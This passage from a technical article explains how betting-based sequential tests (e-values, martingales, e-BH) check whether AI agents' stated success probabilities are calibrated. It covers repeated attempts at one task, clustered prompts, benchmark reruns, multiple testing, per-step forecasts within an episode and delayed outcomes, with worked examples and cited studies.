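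The way Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the missions may explain much of this result. They assigned tasks by a fixed hash of each mission's identifier, which spreads hard tasks through the sequence instead of grouping them. The agents wrote at most 160 tokens per call, at a low sampling temperature, and fixed code scored every answer. The campaign took about four hours on one day, so the models and services had little time to change. In one condition, transport errors removed about 5% of the missions from the analysis, so an outage like the one in the example could have been left out of the data instead of appearing as a run of failures.

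When one agent handed its work to another that used the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. A log listing the two agents' results as consecutive rounds would therefore show strong serial dependence, even though the missions were nearly independent of each other.

These figures are a poor guide to an agent that works for weeks with the same memory and tools. Before the test begins, the operator of such an agent can calculate the autocorrelation from an older log and use it to choose the past record.

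## Several attempts at one task and reruns of one benchmark

Evaluators often run many agents, or one agent many times, on the same set of tasks. A hard task stays hard on every attempt, so its outcomes tend to agree even if the attempts share no memory, tools or network connection. If a tester multiplies the bets on these attempts as though each were a new task, false alarms can be even more common than in the tool-outage example.

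### Eight attempts that succeed or fail together

Suppose an agent attempts every task eight times and states a 50% chance of success before each attempt. Half of the tasks are so easy that all eight attempts succeed, and the other half are so hard that all eight fail. The agent can't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones, so 50% is the correct probability for any single attempt at a randomly drawn task.

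The tester always bets q = 0.6, so a success multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a failure by 0.8. A bet on one attempt is fair, because these two factors average 1. Over a whole task, however, the factors compound to 1.2⁸ = 4.30 or 0.8⁸ = 0.168, and the expected factor is

0.5 × 4.30 + 0.5 × 0.168 = 2.23.

The expected capital more than doubles with every task. Two easy tasks in a row bring the capital to 18.5, and the first success on a third easy task takes it past 20. The probability of three easy tasks in a row is one in eight, so the false-alarm rate within three tasks is 12.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

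The false alarm rate keeps rising if the tester continues. The eighth root of the capital is multiplied by 1.2 after an easy task and by 0.8 after a hard one. This is a fair bet, so Ville's inequality holds for the eighth root. The capital reaches 20 when its eighth root reaches 1.45, and Ville's inequality only limits the chance of that to 69%. Allowing for how far the capital can jump past 20, the chance of a false alarm in this example is between 57% and 69%.

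Shuffling the attempts does not help. Three easy tasks supply 24 successes in any order, and 17 in a row are enough to bring the capital to 22. Similarly, Wang (2026) notes in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a benchmark of how models read price charts, that putting the scores from one market episode in random order removes artefacts of the replay but not the dependence within the episode.

The product fails because anyone who has seen the first attempt knows how the other seven will end. An agent that remembers its earlier attempts has this information too, so the ordinary product of bets is a reasonable test for it, but an agent that starts each attempt with an empty context has no access to the earlier results.

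### Three ways to repair the test

For an agent without such memory, the test should add to the past record one whole task at a time. The null hypothesis is then that each attempt succeeds with its stated probability, given that probability and the record of earlier tasks. This hypothesis allows any dependence between attempts at the same task.

Let a task have m attempts, and let Eⱼ = 1 + λⱼ(pⱼ − Yⱼ) be the factor from attempt j. The tester chooses λⱼ using only the earlier tasks and pⱼ, so under the null hypothesis each Eⱼ has an expected value of 1 given the earlier tasks.

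One repair is to average the factors within a task and multiply the averages across tasks. The average is

A = (E₁ + … + Eₘ)/m.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however strongly the terms depend on each other. So A has expected value 1 given the earlier tasks, and the running product of these averages is a martingale by the same argument as for single outcomes. In the example, A is 1.2 after an easy task and 0.8 after a hard one.

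Another option is to use one attempt per task and ignore the rest. The tester must decide which attempt counts before seeing any outcomes, for instance by always using the first. That attempt's factor has an expected value of 1 on its own, so the product across tasks is again a martingale.

The tester can also bet on the task's mean error, Z, which is the average of pⱼ − Yⱼ over the task's attempts. Under the null hypothesis Z averages zero given the earlier tasks, so the factor 1 + λZ has an expected value of 1 for any stake λ that the tester sets from those tasks alone. A stake between −1 and 1 always keeps the factor from going below zero. If every attempt has the same stake, this is the same bet as the average, since

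(1/m) × the sum of (1 + λ(pⱼ − Yⱼ)) = 1 + λZ.

The tester can use larger stakes after looking at the task's stated probabilities. A positive λ can then be as large as 1/(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean of those probabilities. This requires a slightly stricter null hypothesis, under which each stated probability is correct given all the probabilities stated for that task.

Wang similarly recommends betting on episode-level scores or multiplying e-values for whole blocks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) applies the same principle to experiments in which each user or patient contributes several related measurements, and updates the evidence only when a cluster is complete.

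These repairs still require sequential calibration from one task to the next, so tools that stay broken across tasks cause the same problem as they do with single attempts. Two tasks that depend on the same bug belong in one cluster, and so do the conjectures that a single argument settled in Khaitan and colleagues' experiment.

The number of attempts must not depend on their outcomes. If an agent retries only after a failure, its second attempts are mostly at hard tasks, and in the example above every one of them would fail. The simplest solution in that case is to test only the first attempts.

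### What the repairs cost

Suppose an agent attempts each task eight times, states a 90% chance of success each time, and succeeds on 80% of attempts. The next table gives the approximate number of tasks needed to reject calibration at the 5% level, calculated from the growth rate as before, when the tester uses the best stake for each case. In the middle row, all eight attempts have the same outcome on half of the tasks and are independent on the other half.

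| Correlation between attempts at a task | One attempt per task | Mean error of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 tasks | 10 tasks (80 attempts) |
| 0.5 | 68 tasks | 32 tasks (254 attempts) |
| 1 | 68 tasks | 68 tasks (540 attempts) |

With a correlation of 0, the ordinary product is also valid and needs about 8.4 tasks, so averaging adds little to the number of tasks required even when it is unnecessary. If the correlation is 1, the seven extra attempts add nothing.

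The best stake depends on the correlation between attempts, and falls from about 6.6 when they are independent to 1.1 when they always agree. A tester who uses 1.1 on independent attempts needs 31 tasks instead of 10. Using 6.6 on attempts that always agree is worse, because the capital shrinks in the long run even though the agent is overconfident. It therefore makes sense to start with a small stake and raise it if the mean errors on earlier tasks vary little.

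An evaluator who pays per attempt and has plenty of tasks should run 68 different tasks once each. Repeated attempts are worth paying for when tasks are scarce, or when the evaluator needs them anyway to measure the agent's consistency.

### How strongly attempts agree in practice

The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, the rest being the agent's inconsistency on the same task. With m attempts per task, the design effect is

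1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Eight attempts at one task with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 have a design effect of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.5, so they estimate the success rate about as precisely as 8 / 4.5 ≈ 1.8 independent attempts.

A high rate of agreement alone does not imply a high ρ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also reports a measure of outcome consistency, which is 1 when all runs in a set end the same way and 0 when they split evenly. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on every run of every task would have a consistency of about 0.81 in the long run, but its ρ would be zero and the ordinary product of bets would be valid.

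*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ on seven collections of agent runs, each of which pools runs by several agents or repeated runs by one agent. MiniWoB++ is a set of small simulated web tasks.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use dialogues | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 |
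| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 |
| Live websites | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 91 |
| MiniWoB++, small agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 |
| MiniWoB++, frontier agents | 256 | 32 | 0.81 | 6.7 | 38 |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 459 |
| Code repair, multilingual | 21 | 7 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 21 |

The terminal sessions have only a moderate correlation but the largest design effect, because each task has about 40 runs. A calibration test depends on the correlation between the errors p − Y, which can be much smaller than the correlation between outcomes. If an agent correctly says 95% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, its probabilities already account for the difficulty that runs of the same task share. If the agent says 90% every time, the two correlations are equal.

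Gan and colleagues studied how many of an agent's runs a judge can decide without a human, rather than calibration. The judge is a model that reads the agent's log and scores the agent's chance of success. Their certificate is meant to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the judge's error rate on the automatically decided runs stays within a budget. On MiniWoB++ with small agents, a certificate that assumes independent runs allowed a fine-tuned judge to decide 98% of the runs with an error budget of 20%. When they redrew the tasks at random 3,000 times, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the redraws, although the certificate was supposed to limit this to 5%.

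This failure was limited in scope. With a budget of 10%, the figure for the same judge and collection was 6.9%, and for all other pairs of judge and collection it was at most 3.2%. Gan and colleagues also simulated data with known error rates, including some designed to resemble this collection, and the certificate that assumes independence met its guarantee every time. They attribute this partly to the certificate being conservative, since it corrects for trying 40 score thresholds. A product of bets has no such margin, and the effect of dependence compounds as the bets are multiplied, as the example with eight attempts shows.

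The exact repairs, which use either one run per task or a bound on the average error per task, were valid but approved no automatic decisions on any of the seven collections. With the correction for 40 thresholds, a 10% error budget requires at least 64 decided tasks with no errors, and four of the collections have fewer than 64 tasks in total. Gan and colleagues therefore redraw whole tasks in a bootstrap, which approved between 30% and 84% of the runs wherever the judge was good enough. The bootstrap is approximate, though it improves with more tasks, and it is meant for one planned analysis.

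A betting test on mean errors is exact for any number of tasks and lets the tester check the results repeatedly, but it still needs enough tasks to detect miscalibration. If all attempts at a task agreed, about 13 tasks would be enough to reject a stated 90% when the true rate is 64%. Detecting a smaller error would take more tasks.

### Betting on prompt averages in RADAR

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, use bets on averages to decide whether to adopt a recalibration, meaning a rule that converts a model's confidence scores into better ones. Their method, RADAR, samples several answers per prompt. For each prompt it takes the squared error of the new score minus that of the old one, averaged over the answers. Call this average difference d, and let B be the largest size it can have. The prompt's factor is

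1 − s × d/B,

where s is a stake between 0 and 1. If the recalibration does not reduce the squared error on average, the expected factor is at most 1. Dey and colleagues multiply the factors across independently drawn prompts and average the products for five stakes from 0.05 to 0.9. With H candidate recalibrations, they require a final value of H/α instead of 1/α, so the chance of certifying any candidate that brings no improvement is at most α.

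In 47,400 replayed allocations of stored data, betting adopted a beneficial candidate 42.95% of the time, compared with 15.09% for a standard bound that also accounts for the observed variance. Checks on separate test prompts showed no case in which betting had adopted a harmful candidate. The confidence scores came from token probabilities, but the argument works for any score between 0 and 1, including a probability stated in words.

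RADAR also has an audit for errors that don't show up in the score, such as those of the earlier model that always states 95% but does worse on history than on arithmetic. The audit multiplies the errors of two answers together, weights the product by how similar the answers' features are, and averages the results over many pairs. The average is positive when errors cluster among similar answers.

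Dey and colleagues pair only answers to different prompts. Answers to the same prompt have similar features and often share mistakes, so including those pairs raises the average even if the scores are calibrated. Adding prompts doesn't fix this, because the bias shrinks no faster than the statistic's random variation. An audit that treats all answers as independent can therefore reject calibrated scores.

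In seven simulated settings with calibrated scores, the prompt-level audit rejected 4.9% to 5.9% of the time at a nominal 5% level. In another, where the audit learned its features from data, it rejected 6.3% of the time. The audit's guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of prompts and covers only one look at the data, so the audit cannot simply replace a betting test in continuous monitoring. But it could help a tester find features worth betting on in a later test with new prompts.

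### Different prompts that are nearly the same

Grouping by task identifier is not always enough. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) converted the prompts of 15 benchmarks and benchmark categories into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and measured how strongly the vectors cluster. On their scale, 0.5 means random scatter and 1 means strong clustering. The 15 scores ranged from 0.61 for a set of copyright-related requests to 0.90 for questions on world history.

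Similar wording doesn't prove that outcomes are correlated, so Llewellyn and colleagues also ran two small models 25 times on each of four sets of adversarial prompts. They then fitted a statistical model in which all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. Its average error on held-out results was 4% to 73% lower than that of statistical models without clusters. They estimate that counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The upper end may not be typical, because adversarial benchmarks often contain many variants of one attack.

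In a betting test, variants of one question can go into one cluster, as repeated attempts do. The tester should define the clusters from the prompts before seeing outcomes, and run all prompts in a cluster together so that the capital can change when the cluster is complete. If it is unclear whether prompts belong in the same cluster, the tester should group them, because splitting related prompts puts the false-alarm guarantee at risk, whereas an overly broad cluster only reduces power.

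### Running the same benchmark again

When the same model answers the same questions a second time, the outcomes are largely predictable from the first run. In the extreme case where the model repeats its answers exactly, if the first run ends with a capital of 5, the second does too, and multiplying them gives 25 without any new evidence. The product of two identical runs reaches 20 whenever a single run reaches 4.47, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of that at 22%. With three identical runs, a single run only has to reach 2.71, and the bound rises to 37%.

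The average of the runs' final values is still a valid e-value, because each run's final value is an e-value. In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang (2019) recommend a weighted average when several analyses use one public dataset. They also prove that if a rule treats all the e-values alike and is valid under every form of dependence, the plain average is at least as large as that rule's result whenever the result exceeds 1.

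Their proof uses a lottery among K testers. The prizes are any K possible e-values whose average a is greater than 1. With probability 1/a, the testers receive these values in random order; otherwise they all receive 0. Each tester's expected value is 1, so each has a valid e-value, and the combined value must also have an expected value of at most 1. If the combining rule gives F for those K numbers, the combined value is F with probability 1/a and at least 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least F/a, so F cannot exceed a.

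The average has to include every run, even those that ended with low capital. If a tester uses the first run's outcomes to decide when to end the second, the second capital is no longer an e-value, as with the status page in the previous section. To avoid this, the tester can fix the length of each run in advance or let each run stop based only on its own outcomes. For continuous monitoring of two runs, it is simpler to reject when either capital reaches 40. Each run then has a false-alarm chance of at most 2.5%, so the total is at most 5%, whatever the dependence between the runs.

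Testing an updated model on the old questions raises much the same problem. Its answers will differ somewhat, but questions that were hard for the old version are often hard for the new one. The tester must therefore not use the old version's results, even just its overall success rate, to choose bets on the new one. Suppose a calibrated model answers the same 100 questions twice, always states 90%, and gives identical answers both times. A tester who sets q to the first run's success rate and uses it to bet on the second run ends with an expected capital of about 13, because any luck in the choice of questions counts twice.

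If every version gets new, unrelated questions, the tester may use everything learned from older versions to choose q, and may multiply the resulting e-values to test the claim that every version is calibrated. If only one set of questions is available, the tester can reserve part of it for each later version. The questions then run out sooner, but each part supplies new evidence.

### Choosing among many tests

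A tester can stop at any time when following one capital with one betting rule, but cannot try 20 ways of asking for a probability and report only the one with the largest capital. If a calibrated model had a 5% chance of a false alarm under each of 20 prompts, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one test rejects calibration would be 64%. A tester who opens 20 accounts with one unit each has invested 20 units, and has to count the losses in the other accounts.

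The choice of order can be even more misleading. Suppose a model states 50% on 20 tasks and succeeds on ten of them. A tester places no bet on the first task, then always gives the previous outcome a 75% chance of repeating. If the tester sorts the log so that all successes come first, the outcome repeats 18 times and changes once, and the capital is 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5, or about 739. Henzi and colleagues note that the maximum over all orders is generally not an e-value.

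The simplest correction is to choose a prompt using one set of tasks, then test it once on new tasks at the usual threshold. The tester can try any number of prompts on the first set.

If all the tests use the same tasks or the tester already has the results, the correction depends on what the tester wants to claim. To reject the claim that the model is calibrated under all K prompts, the tester can average the K e-values and compare the average with 1/α. With 20 prompts and α = 5%, the e-values must add up to at least 400. Two prompts with e-values of 250 each would be enough, but the test would not show under which prompts the model is miscalibrated.

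To identify which prompts give miscalibrated probabilities, the tester can divide α by K and require a capital of 400 for each prompt. The chance of wrongly flagging any prompt is then at most 5%, whatever the dependence. Capital grows exponentially and log(400) is twice log(20), so each test needs about twice as many outcomes as it would to reach 20. With 1,000 tests, each would need about 3.3 times as many. The tester may also divide α unequally, giving most of it to the prompt users will see, as long as the shares are fixed in advance.

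Separate verdicts are worth the extra data only if someone needs them. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares a direct estimate for a whole population with one assembled from separate intervals for J equally important categories. In an idealized symmetric case, the assembled interval is at least √J times as wide as the direct one, and a decision based on it takes on the order of J times as many observations. For one verdict on a mixture of ten task categories, drawing tasks at random from the mixture and keeping a single capital is therefore much better.

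A tester checking many models or prompts may tolerate a few false rejections if they are a small share of all rejections. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, which is counted as zero if nothing is rejected. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced a procedure to control it with p-values in 1995. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapted the procedure to e-values and named it e-BH. The tester sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), and rejects the k null hypotheses with the largest e-values.

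Suppose 20 models are tested for calibration and the five largest e-values are 500, 150, 140, 110 and 60. At α = 5%, the e-BH thresholds for the first five places are 400, 200, 133, 100 and 80. The fourth e-value passes its threshold and no later one does, so e-BH rejects calibration for the top four models. Testing each model at α/20 would reject calibration only for the top model.

The proof uses the fact that if e-BH rejects R null hypotheses, each of them has an e-value e of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/K. Each wrong rejection adds 1/R to the share of rejections that are wrong, so this share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values for all true null hypotheses. There are at most K of these e-values, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most α.

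This argument doesn't require independence, which is useful when 20 models answer the same questions and do badly on the same ones. The p-value procedure needs independence or a suitable form of positive dependence. Under arbitrary dependence, its false discovery rate can exceed the target by a factor of up to about log K, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). However, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, which reduces its power.

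*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) proves that a tester running many tests may apply e-BH at any stopping time if every capital is an e-process relative to the combined record of all the tests. It is not enough for each capital to be an e-process relative to its own test's record. If the first model finishes a benchmark before the second begins, the combined record shows which questions are hard, and the second model's capital may no longer be an e-process relative to that record. The tester can avoid this by giving each question to all the models at the same time and updating every capital before the next question. If the questions are unrelated, the combined record then doesn't help predict the next outcome.

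## Probabilities stated at every step of one episode

An episode is one agent run of many steps that ends in a single outcome. If an agent states its chance of eventual success at each of 50 steps, the tester has 50 probabilities and only one outcome to compare them with, whereas repeated attempts at a task each have their own outcome.

### Why the bets cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose an agent learns nothing about its chances during a ten-step episode and correctly states a 50% chance of success at every step. The tester bets q = 0.6 on each statement and multiplies all ten factors once the outcome arrives. A success gives 1.2¹⁰ = 6.19 and a failure gives 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, so the average is 3.15 instead of 1. Two successful episodes in a row bring the capital to 38, so a calibrated agent has a 25% chance of a false alarm within two episodes.

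The product fails because a single outcome settles all ten bets, so none is settled before the tester places the next.

Averaging the factors works here too, but only with weights fixed in advance, because an episode's length can depend on its outcome. Suppose half of all episodes succeed at the first step and end there. The other half fail after nine more steps, at each of which the agent correctly says 0% and the tester bets nothing. If the tester uses q = 0.6 against the initial 50%, the factors average 1.2 over the one step of a success and 0.98 over the ten steps of a failure. The mean of these two values is 1.09, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value. If the tester instead assigns a tenth of the capital to each possible step and leaves any unused part unbet, the values are 1.02 and 0.98, and their mean is 1.

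### Betting on revisions

The average doesn't measure how the stated probabilities relate to each other. If an agent expects to say 80% at the next step, it should say 80% now.

Write c_now for the current statement and c_next for the next one. The null hypothesis is that every statement equals the chance of success given the history of the episode so far. The next statement is then the chance of success given a longer history. Averaging it over everything that could happen in the next step gives back the current chance, a rule known as the tower property:

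expected c_next given the history so far = c_now.

The statements therefore form a martingale, and the last term of the sequence is the outcome itself, 1 or 0. The tester can bet on each revision with the factor

1 + λ(c_next − c_now), with λ between −1/(1 − c_now) and 1/c_now.

A positive λ is now a bet that the stated probability will rise. The limits on λ still keep the factor from going below zero. Under the null hypothesis, the expected factor is 1, and the next stated probability settles each bet before the tester places another. The product of the factors is therefore valid at every step, so the tester may stop mid-episode.

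This is like trading a ticket that pays 1 if the episode succeeds, priced at the agent's stated probability. At each step, the tester buys or sells tickets at the current price and closes the position at the next price. In the ten-step example, the price stays the same until the end, so the first nine factors are exactly 1 and the last is 1.2 or 0.8.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove that each forecast equals the chance of the outcome given all forecasts so far if and only if the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a martingale. So if an agent is miscalibrated in this sense, some bet on a revision has a positive expected profit. Wilkinson and Ferro know of no test for whether a general sequence of numbers is a martingale, so they build their own test from transformed forecasts. Probabilities are easier to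 test directly because they stay between 0 and 1, which limits the possible loss on each bet. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* relies on the same limits.

### An agent whose confidence drifts upwards

Suppose an agent always states success probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% over the five steps of an episode, while its true chance of success stays at 50%. A tester who has noticed this pattern in earlier episodes bets four times that the next stated probability will be higher, then bets against success.

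| Revision | Stake λ | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| 60% to 70% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 70% to 80% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.33 |
| 80% to 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.46 |
| 90% to success | −1 | 0.9 | 1.32 |
| 90% to failure | −1 | 1.9 | 2.78 |

The capital grows whether the episode succeeds or fails. Its logarithm rises by 0.65 per episode on average, so the test needs about 4.6 episodes to reject calibration at the 5% level. It would need about 11 if it placed the same stake on the final statement alone. A test of the first statement alone would have no power, because the 50% it gives is correct.

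If the agent instead succeeded 90% of the time, its final statements would be correct and a test of those would find no miscalibration. Bets on the four rises would still multiply the capital by 1.46 in every episode and bring it past 20 in the eighth. These bets don't use outcomes, but they can't replace a test that does, because an agent that always says 70% never revises its number before the end and so leaves them nothing to test.

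Real agents drift less regularly, but their average stated probabilities can shift a lot. In Kaddour and colleagues' patch reviews, Claude Opus 4.5's average rose from 17% at the three-quarter point to 61% for the finished patch. Calibrated probabilities for the same tasks would average to the success rate at every point. When episodes end at different times, this holds only if finished episodes stay in the average as 1 or 0. If the reviewer still had all its earlier information when it saw the finished patch, a stake of λ = 1 on this rise would have an expected factor of 1.44.

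That condition is needed because the tower property requires each statement to use at least the information behind the earlier ones. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how a baseball forecast can violate it. Suppose a team wins every game in which it leads 2–0, but only 75% of games in which it leads 2–1. An algorithm that uses only the current score gives 100% at 2–0 and drops to 75% if the other side scores. Each number matches the record for that score, but anyone who remembers the 2–0 lead can profit by betting on the team at 75%. An agent that summarises or discards its earlier steps when its context fills up could fail in the same way.

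Steps without a usable number cause little trouble, because the tester can leave the bet open until the next number arrives, or until the outcome if none does. Substituting 0.5 for a missing number is worse here than in a test of single answers. If an agent says 90%, omits a number at the next step and then says 90% again, the substitution makes it appear to drop to 50% and recover, and a tester can bet on the recovery.

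### Excess movement in beliefs

Economists had already used the martingale property to test people's beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin define *movement* as the sum of squared revisions and *uncertainty* as c(1 − c), which is largest at 50%. For a calibrated forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is therefore probably not updating correctly.

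The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(c_next − c_now)² − [c_now(1 − c_now) − c_next(1 − c_next)] = (1 − 2c_now)(c_next − c_now).

This is a revision multiplied by a number known beforehand, so its expected value is zero. It is also a bet of the kind described above, with λ proportional to 1 − 2c_now, and it wins when the stated probabilities move back towards 50%.

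The tester turns it into an e-process by multiplying together a factor of 1 + κ × (excess movement) for each step. Each factor stays non-negative for any κ from −1 to 8. The tester uses a positive κ to bet on too much movement and a negative κ to bet on too little, so the bet on too much can be far larger. Augenblick and Rabin find a similar asymmetry. A single episode can provide strong evidence of too much movement but not of too little, because some calibrated forecasters usually reach certainty in many tiny steps.

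For an episode that starts at 50%, the expected total movement up to the outcome is 0.25, so four times the movement is an e-value. A movement of 5 is enough to reject at the 5% level. Augenblick and Rabin get the same threshold from Markov's inequality, then lower it to 2.69 by bounding the variance. For many episodes, they use a normal approximation, which they recommend only when total movement is at least 3, whereas the betting version needs no approximation.

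They applied their test to 593,218 reports by 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events. Movement in the volunteers' forecasts was 20% higher than the reduction in uncertainty. Movement was about 7% lower than the reduction for a baseball website's algorithm, and 4.6% higher for a large betting market.

Excess movement is poorly suited to detecting the drifting agent above. The steady rise of the agent's stated probability away from 50% counts as too little movement (−0.12 per episode), while the final revision counts as too much (+0.32 on average when half the episodes fail). If the tester uses one fixed κ, losses on one part of the episode partly cancel gains on the other. Augenblick and Rabin expect other tests to be better at detecting drift in one direction.

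Researchers have begun to measure the same properties in language models. *Martingale Score* (2025) regresses changes in belief on prior beliefs; the slope should be zero. A positive slope means entrenchment, where beliefs move further in the direction they already lean. The paper found entrenchment when models reasoned about real events and academic papers.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite when five frontier models chose batches of simulated experiments. The models overreacted to new data on both measures, most strongly after the first batch. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to belong to the best candidate, so the beliefs in this study were not probabilities that the models stated themselves. Errors in those estimates can make even a perfectly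 rational agent appear to overreact, so Akke and colleagues corrected for them.

A tester of stated probabilities should not make this correction, because random jumps in an agent's number are a fault in what the user sees. Under Augenblick and Rabin's model of independent errors, random variation with a standard deviation of five percentage points adds 0.005 to the expected movement per step. Over 50 steps this adds 0.25, which equals the entire expected movement of a calibrated episode that starts at 50%.

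### Training an agent to predict its own outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara trained small agents to state the probability that the current episode would succeed given its history. Under the null hypothesis above, the agent's stated probability equals this conditional probability. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, the simulated household. After each attempt, the agent received a reward for every step, which was higher the closer the probability stated at that step was to the outcome.

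Over all steps, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on which of four rewards Hathidara used. The share of successful episodes stayed at about 20%, but failed episodes last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successes. Much of the improvement came from learning this low rate, and the average stated probability fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

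An agent that always said 5.7% would have almost no calibration error over all steps, although its first statement should average 20%. A betting test of the first statements would need only about 25 independent episodes to reject the hypothesis that this agent is calibrated. The trained agents have the same problem, but it is milder. The two agents whose rewards gave the lowest error over all steps, 0.053 and 0.054, had the highest error over the first three steps, 0.133 and 0.116. Both stated about 10% on average in those early steps, roughly half the success rate.

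Hathidara also asked why stated probabilities might be higher in successful episodes than in failed ones. The task may be easy, the episode may be going well, or the step number may indicate the outcome because failed episodes run longer. To separate these explanations, he compared steps within the same task, then only those that also had the same step number. He measured the chance that a step from a successful episode has a higher stated probability than one from a failed episode, where 0.5 means the stated probability gives no information about the outcome.

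Over all steps, the untrained agent scored 0.74 and the trained agents scored 0.74 to 0.80. A rule that used only the step number scored 0.82 or more. In the first three steps, where that rule is useless, training raised the score from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among attempts at the same task, training made no clear difference, with a score of 0.61 before and 0.59 to 0.66 after. The trained agents had learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In TextWorld, a set of text games, attempts at the same task did become easier to tell apart at the start, although Hathidara could not show that the calibration reward was responsible.

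A tester can let q depend on the step number to detect the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found.

Hathidara computed error bars for the experiments on recorded episodes by resampling single steps, and notes that they understate the uncertainty because the steps of an episode share an outcome. If an agent states the same probability at all 30 steps of every episode, these error bars are too narrow by a factor of about √30, or 5.5. For the live experiments, he resampled whole tasks.

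### Testing whether the current episode will succeed

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also runs a sequential test over an agent's steps, but its null hypothesis is that the current episode will succeed. A false alarm therefore means flagging an episode that would have succeeded. The test is meant to stop failing runs early, and a rejection is not evidence about whether anyone's probabilities are calibrated.

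After each step, a second model called a verifier scores the work so far. The test statistic is the probability of the scores so far among failed episodes, divided by their probability among successful ones. By Bayes' rule, this equals the current odds of failure divided by the odds at the start. If an agent's statements were calibrated given its history, they could supply those odds directly. With a success rate of r at the start, the test would flag an episode when

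c/(1 − c) ≤ α × r/(1 − r).

At α = 5%, this means a stated probability below 4.8% if half of all episodes succeed, but below 31% if nine in ten do. Stopping whenever c falls below α does not control false alarms, even if c is calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a calibrated score that is 0.5% for 99% of episodes and 50% for the rest. Stopping every episode with a score of 1% or less would stop about half of the episodes that would have succeeded.

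In practice, they estimate the ratio from past episodes with known outcomes, so the estimated ratio is not an exact e-process and the threshold 1/α loses its guarantee. They instead set the threshold using the highest value the statistic reached in each of a separate set of successful episodes. This set needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) episodes, where δ is the accepted chance that the threshold is too low. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, they use 4.5% for α and 0.5% for δ, which requires 116 successful episodes on top of the data for estimating the ratio. They found that a few hundred past episodes were enough in total, while results with 100 were noisier. The past and new episodes must be independent draws from the same distribution.

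Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with three agents, and it kept false alarms below the chosen level throughout. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their method flagged 78% of failing episodes and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's score directly as a probability flagged 84% of failures, but also 60% of successes. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged episodes cut token use by 16% and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. The method worked there even though the verifier was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.184, because it only needs scores that differ between successes and failures.

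## Outcomes that arrive late, go missing or are graded wrongly

The tests described so far require the correct outcome of each forecast before the next bet. In practice, a model may make new forecasts every day about events a week away, some runs crash without producing an outcome, and graders make mistakes. Any of these can cause a false alarm or hide miscalibration.

### A fixed delay

Suppose a model forecasts two days ahead and states 50% every day. One flip of a fair coin decides the outcomes of days 1 and 2, another decides days 3 and 4, and so on. Each forecast is correct given what is known at the time. For example, the model forecasts day 4 on day 2, before the coin for days 3 and 4 lands. A tester who always bets q = 0.75 multiplies the capital by 1.5 after a success and halves it after a failure. Over each pair of days the capital changes by a factor of 2.25 or 0.25, which average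 1.25, so the plain product is no longer a fair bet.

Let h be the number of rounds from a forecast to its outcome. In the earlier sections h was 1, and here it is 2. Calibration now means that each stated probability is correct given the record at the time of the forecast. Arnold and colleagues point out that this condition does not specify how outcomes less than h rounds apart depend on each other.

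Their solution is to split the rounds into h interleaved streams. The first stream contains rounds 1, 1 + h, 1 + 2h and so on, the second starts at round 2, and the last at round h. Within a stream, each outcome is known by the time of the next forecast, so the tester can multiply the bets as usual. The capital is the average over the streams:

Mₜ = (1/h) × (product of stream 1 + … + product of stream h).

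The tester must fix q when the model makes its forecast, but may use every outcome known by then, including those from other streams.

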